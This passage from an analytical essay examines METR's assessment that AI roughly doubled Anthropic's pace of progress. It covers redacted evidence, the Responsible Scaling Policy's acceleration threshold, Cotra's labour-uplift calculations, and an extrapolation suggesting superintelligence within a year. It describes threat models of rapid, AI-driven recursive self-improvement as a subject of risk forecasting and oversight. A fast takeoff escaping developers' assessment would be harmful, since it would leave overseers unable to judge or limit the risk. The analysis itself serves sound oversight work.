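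METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean part of its apparent acceleration wasn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.9 could still be the better guide to its progress.

The estimate also depends on the earlier period used for comparison. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic's comparatively slow growth before October 2025 among the reasons the estimate could be too high, along with overfitting to the benchmarks. A pace of 28.5 points a year is 1.9 times an earlier pace of 15, but would be only 1.4 times an earlier pace of 20.

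METR's overall judgement that progress was about twice as fast also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most, but not all, of the team shared that judgement. It applies to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and left out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

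### What the unreleased models added

Anthropic's public models had made one jump, at Mythos Preview, and their rate of improvement had not clearly changed afterwards. A one-off jump explained this at least as well as a lasting acceleration.

The two explanations imply different scores for later models. After a one-off jump, progress should return to its old rate from a higher starting point. If the old rate was 15 points a year and the jump added about six, Anthropic would gain 21 points over the year. With a sustained speedup to 1.9 times the old rate, it would gain 28.5. The difference of seven or eight points is larger than the usual uncertainty in a score, so models from late in the year are the most informative, but the company had not released some of them.

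Mowshowitz reports that adding the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9 times. More importantly, the newer models stayed on the steeper trend line, which is evidence against a single jump followed by a return to the old pace.

Brinsa notes that METR also dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Release dates partly reflect business decisions. If a company finishes a model in June and releases it in September, a chart of releases makes its research look three months behind where it was. Employees can also use a model to help develop its successor before the public knows the model exists.

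A commenter on the forum LessWrong redrew METR's chart in several ways (dprkay, 2026, in *dprkay's Shortform*) and found that an intermediate possibility, a jump at Mythos Preview combined with a slope about 1.65 times as steep as before, also fits the data well. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. Kwa's estimate for the second quarter is consistent with this, since a labour uplift of 2.5 would make overall progress about 1.4 times as fast by Greenblatt's rule of thumb. The chart includes too few models, and its errors are too large, to determine when the pace changed.

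### Training compute and AI's share

Anthropic trained its models with more and more computing power throughout the period. If that power grows at a steady rate, it adds about the same number of AECI points each year, which can explain progress but not an acceleration. METR had access to the internal figures and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration.

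As dprkay points out, that conclusion might mean only that compute did not start doubling faster, which would still allow one unusually large model. Training compute is also distinct from experiment compute, and a company with fast-growing revenue can buy more of both and hire more people. Of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment, two mentioned hiring as a cause, and one of them named it as the biggest. Another favoured a cause unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

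METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. If that is right and the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed.

One researcher gave a possible reason for the speed-up. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they could try far more. Staff also saw "signs of life" in more autonomous work, but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. METR therefore found a speed-up in work that people still directed, which doesn't show recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's strict sense.

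### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removal, and it described the missing material in a table. The material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need roughly these measurements to judge whether AI or other causes explain the faster progress.

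Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. In a post that AP reported and Brinsa quotes, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

The commercial reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of what made Anthropic faster would help its competitors. METR's researchers saw the redacted material and reached their own view. But METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Another team with the same access might have reached a noticeably different figure, and readers cannot judge how different.

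### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

A factor of two matters for Anthropic's own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it will assess and limit the risks of its models. The version in force since July 2026 includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it under two conditions:

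1. It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga reported that Anthropic also lowered its confidence in that assessment because its models had begun to reach the top of the scale on its most concrete tests.

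METR read a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

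The public statement was literally consistent with the private figures, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the difference is 1.5%, and the uncertainty is many times larger. Readers of the public version could reasonably have thought that Anthropic was some way below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both judgements can be right, because an early warning is meant to come before the danger is high.

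Anthropic moved closer to this view in its IPO filing, where it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

The policy's wording leaves room for disagreement. "Expects" and "plausible" are weak conditions, and METR's guess of 80% is enough to make AI a plausible cause. But the policy refers to overall capabilities, whereas METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. The policy also compares today's pace with the fastest sustained past rate, so an unusually slow earlier period would be the wrong baseline. Since the estimate is 1.9 with a range that extends down to 1.1, Cotra's reading is reasonable, but it isn't the only one consistent with METR's published figures.

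### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers much more than twice as fast.

The first separates software from hardware. Let s be the share of progress that software supplied before the acceleration. If software progress becomes m times as fast and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, then:

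overall pace = s × m + (1 − s)

Setting the overall pace to 2 gives m = (1 + s) / s. Software must now advance three times as fast if it supplied half of the progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two thirds. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step concerns experiments. Suppose labour and experiment compute are equally important, so that research output is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old path, making software progress m times as fast takes m² times as much labour. Making it two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

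In the third step, Cotra allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ones sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. She guesses that after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift is about tenfold. She compares this to a time warp in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day outside.

The answer depends heavily on METR's estimate of the overall pace. The table applies the first two steps to several values within METR's range.

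| Overall pace | Labour uplift if software supplied half of progress | Labour uplift if it supplied two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 1.4 times | 3.2-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 2 times | 9-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 3 times | 25-fold | 16-fold |

If progress is 1.4 times as fast as before, the result is close to Kwa's spring estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift. If it is twice as fast, researchers have gained several times as much as most outsiders thought likely.

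Constant growth in training compute is the best-supported assumption in the first step, because METR checked it. The conversion from AECI to effective compute is less well supported. It assumes that each additional point still represents the same proportional gain in effective compute, and nobody can be sure of that near the top of the scale.

The square in the second step is a simplification. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour gives an uplift of 5.3 to 7.4 for a doubled pace, instead of 6.3 to 9. The uplift could be under four with the highest exponent he found somewhat plausible, or nearly 40 with the lowest. The calculation also attributes the whole acceleration to AI. If AI supplied 80% of it, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, and the required uplift would fall to between 4.8 and 6.8.

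Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find, however, looks small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that research inputs had to triple every year to maintain the old pace. If software advances 2.5 times as fast for six months, researchers get through 15 months' worth of ideas, nine more than usual. Making up for those nine months takes 2.3 times as much research effort (3 to the power 0.75). Under the square rule, this multiplies the necessary labour by 5.2, so an initial uplift of 6.3 would have to grow to more than 30 to sustain the faster pace.

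Hardly anyone believes that AI gives Anthropic a thirtyfold uplift. So if the pace of progress doubled and stayed doubled for months, another assumption in the calculation must be wrong. The economists may have overestimated how quickly ideas get harder to find, or labour may matter more, relative to experiments, than they assumed. Alternatively, the doubling may be very recent or partly due to causes other than AI.

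Cotra supports her tenfold estimate with informal reports by Anthropic's staff of a 12-fold gain from internal models. The reports came from Slack polls in October, where people voted with emoji. Brinsa gives 12 as the average answer, while EconoTimes describes it as the top of the range. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In the spring, staff had reported a fourfold gain when Kwa's central estimate was 2.5. If they exaggerated by the same proportion in October, the real gain would be about 7.5. That is within Cotra's range of four to nine, but the agreement means little because her range is wide and the correction is crude.

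### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra then considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded. In her words, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

A simple version of such an extrapolation gives a similar date. Suppose the staff's estimates are correct, so the labour uplift tripled from four in March to 12 in October. Anthropic's AECI, rising at 29 points a year, gained about 17 points in those seven months. Suppose also that every further 17 points triples the uplift again. Under Cotra's first two steps, with software supplying half of the old pace of 15 points a year, the next 17 points take five months, the following 17 take three, then two, then one. The intervals shrink so quickly that even an infinite series of them adds up to only a little over a year.

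The extrapolation omits Cotra's third step, the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which changes the result. An uplift that triples over 17 points grows by 6.7% per point, and under the square-root rule that adds only about 3% to research effort. The economists estimated that each point had to add 15% to research effort for the loop to sustain itself, or 7% under a more generous estimate of software progress. By either standard, the acceleration would fade unless Anthropic kept adding people and computing power faster. The extrapolation would also require Anthropic to train and test whole generations of models within weeks in the later intervals.

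METR's private evidence may contradict the economists' numbers. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and according to Mowshowitz, it saw no strong diminishing returns either. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind these findings, so outsiders cannot test the forecast's most important assumption, which is how quickly research is becoming harder inside the company.

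Even if progress on the AECI accelerated greatly, superintelligence might not arrive on Cotra's schedule, because models might remain mediocre at work that is hard to grade, such as choosing research directions. Cotra's extrapolation is best understood as a reason to take a very fast takeoff seriously, but it is too sensitive to its assumptions to serve as a central forecast.

### Who was surprised

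Cotra called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She thought that, taken at face value, it suggested much shorter timelines than most outside projections, including *AI 2027*.

According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. In the spring, Greenblatt had also thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was as useful as having staff who worked four times faster. He wrote for Redwood Research that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe it was. Cotra's calculation, which Greenblatt helped to model, implies an even larger gain. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. These prior views make it less likely that the evaluators found a large acceleration because they expected one.

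Mowshowitz was not surprised and changed his views only slightly. He pointed out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier. He thought people inside the laboratories had been saying much the same thing for some time, and that those who now changed their minds should have listened sooner. He endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

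Todd reached a similar forecast from different data. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he extended Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads, and found that AI could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of 2027. His extrapolation relies on Claude's ratings of its own role rather than on the AECI. Narayanan's objection still applies because the figures measure delegation, and a laboratory can delegate more work without progressing faster.

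### A delayed version of an older speed-up

The most interesting reply from sceptics is that Anthropic's progress did double in speed, but not for the reason given. They start from an earlier acceleration across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

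The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models showed no such change that year. Their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, which is visible even in the public index. So each company sped up once, by a similar factor, and the industry's leading edge is not moving four times as fast as it originally did. On this view, Anthropic may have gained in 2025 what OpenAI had gained from reinforcement learning a year earlier. In 2024 nobody attributed OpenAI's gain to coding agents, because the agents were not yet good enough.

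This explanation would account for the smaller acceleration METR found when it included all developers' models, and for the role of other factors in late 2025. The unreleased models do not count against it either, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, and a lasting change in method can produce a lasting change in slope.

This explanation fits less well with METR's judgement that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration. METR's researchers saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning, so they could have considered this explanation, but readers cannot see why they gave it less weight. The two accounts are also compatible, because a new training method may have brought the first increase and AI may then have kept the pace from falling back as the method's easy gains ran out.

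### Evidence from other companies

The delayed speed-up would be less convincing if OpenAI accelerated again in 2026, and there is some sign that it did. OpenAI published how well 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 predicted a fixed set of text from its own codebase, measured by log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

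The results are for base models, before any reinforcement learning, so a late start on reasoning models cannot explain them. They could instead reflect larger training runs or training data that more closely resembled OpenAI's code. The faster trend has also lasted less than a year. A sevenfold change in this measure does not mean that capabilities improve seven times as fast, because a small drop in prediction error can correspond to a large or a small gain in useful skills. The data make it more likely that something changed outside Anthropic too, but they do not show that AI caused it.

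*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses different internal data to argue that AI remains far less capable in real work than on benchmarks. It compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on tasks their staff gave to AI. An extrapolation for 1 September gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

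Short horizons do not rule out a large speed-up, since researchers can hand over thousands of small tasks and check the results. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to bad requests. If a fifth of real tasks are impossible or too vague, an agent that completes all the others will only just reach 80%. The slow growth is a stronger point, because if agents are improving much more slowly at real research tasks than at benchmark tasks, the AECI overstates how much better they are getting at the work that feeds back into AI progress.

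Naam could not make the same comparison for Anthropic because the company had not published equally detailed data. He called it irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress to withhold the most compelling evidence of that. Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google in using AI for research, and its records would show whether it is. If so, their figures are weak evidence of Anthropic's pace.
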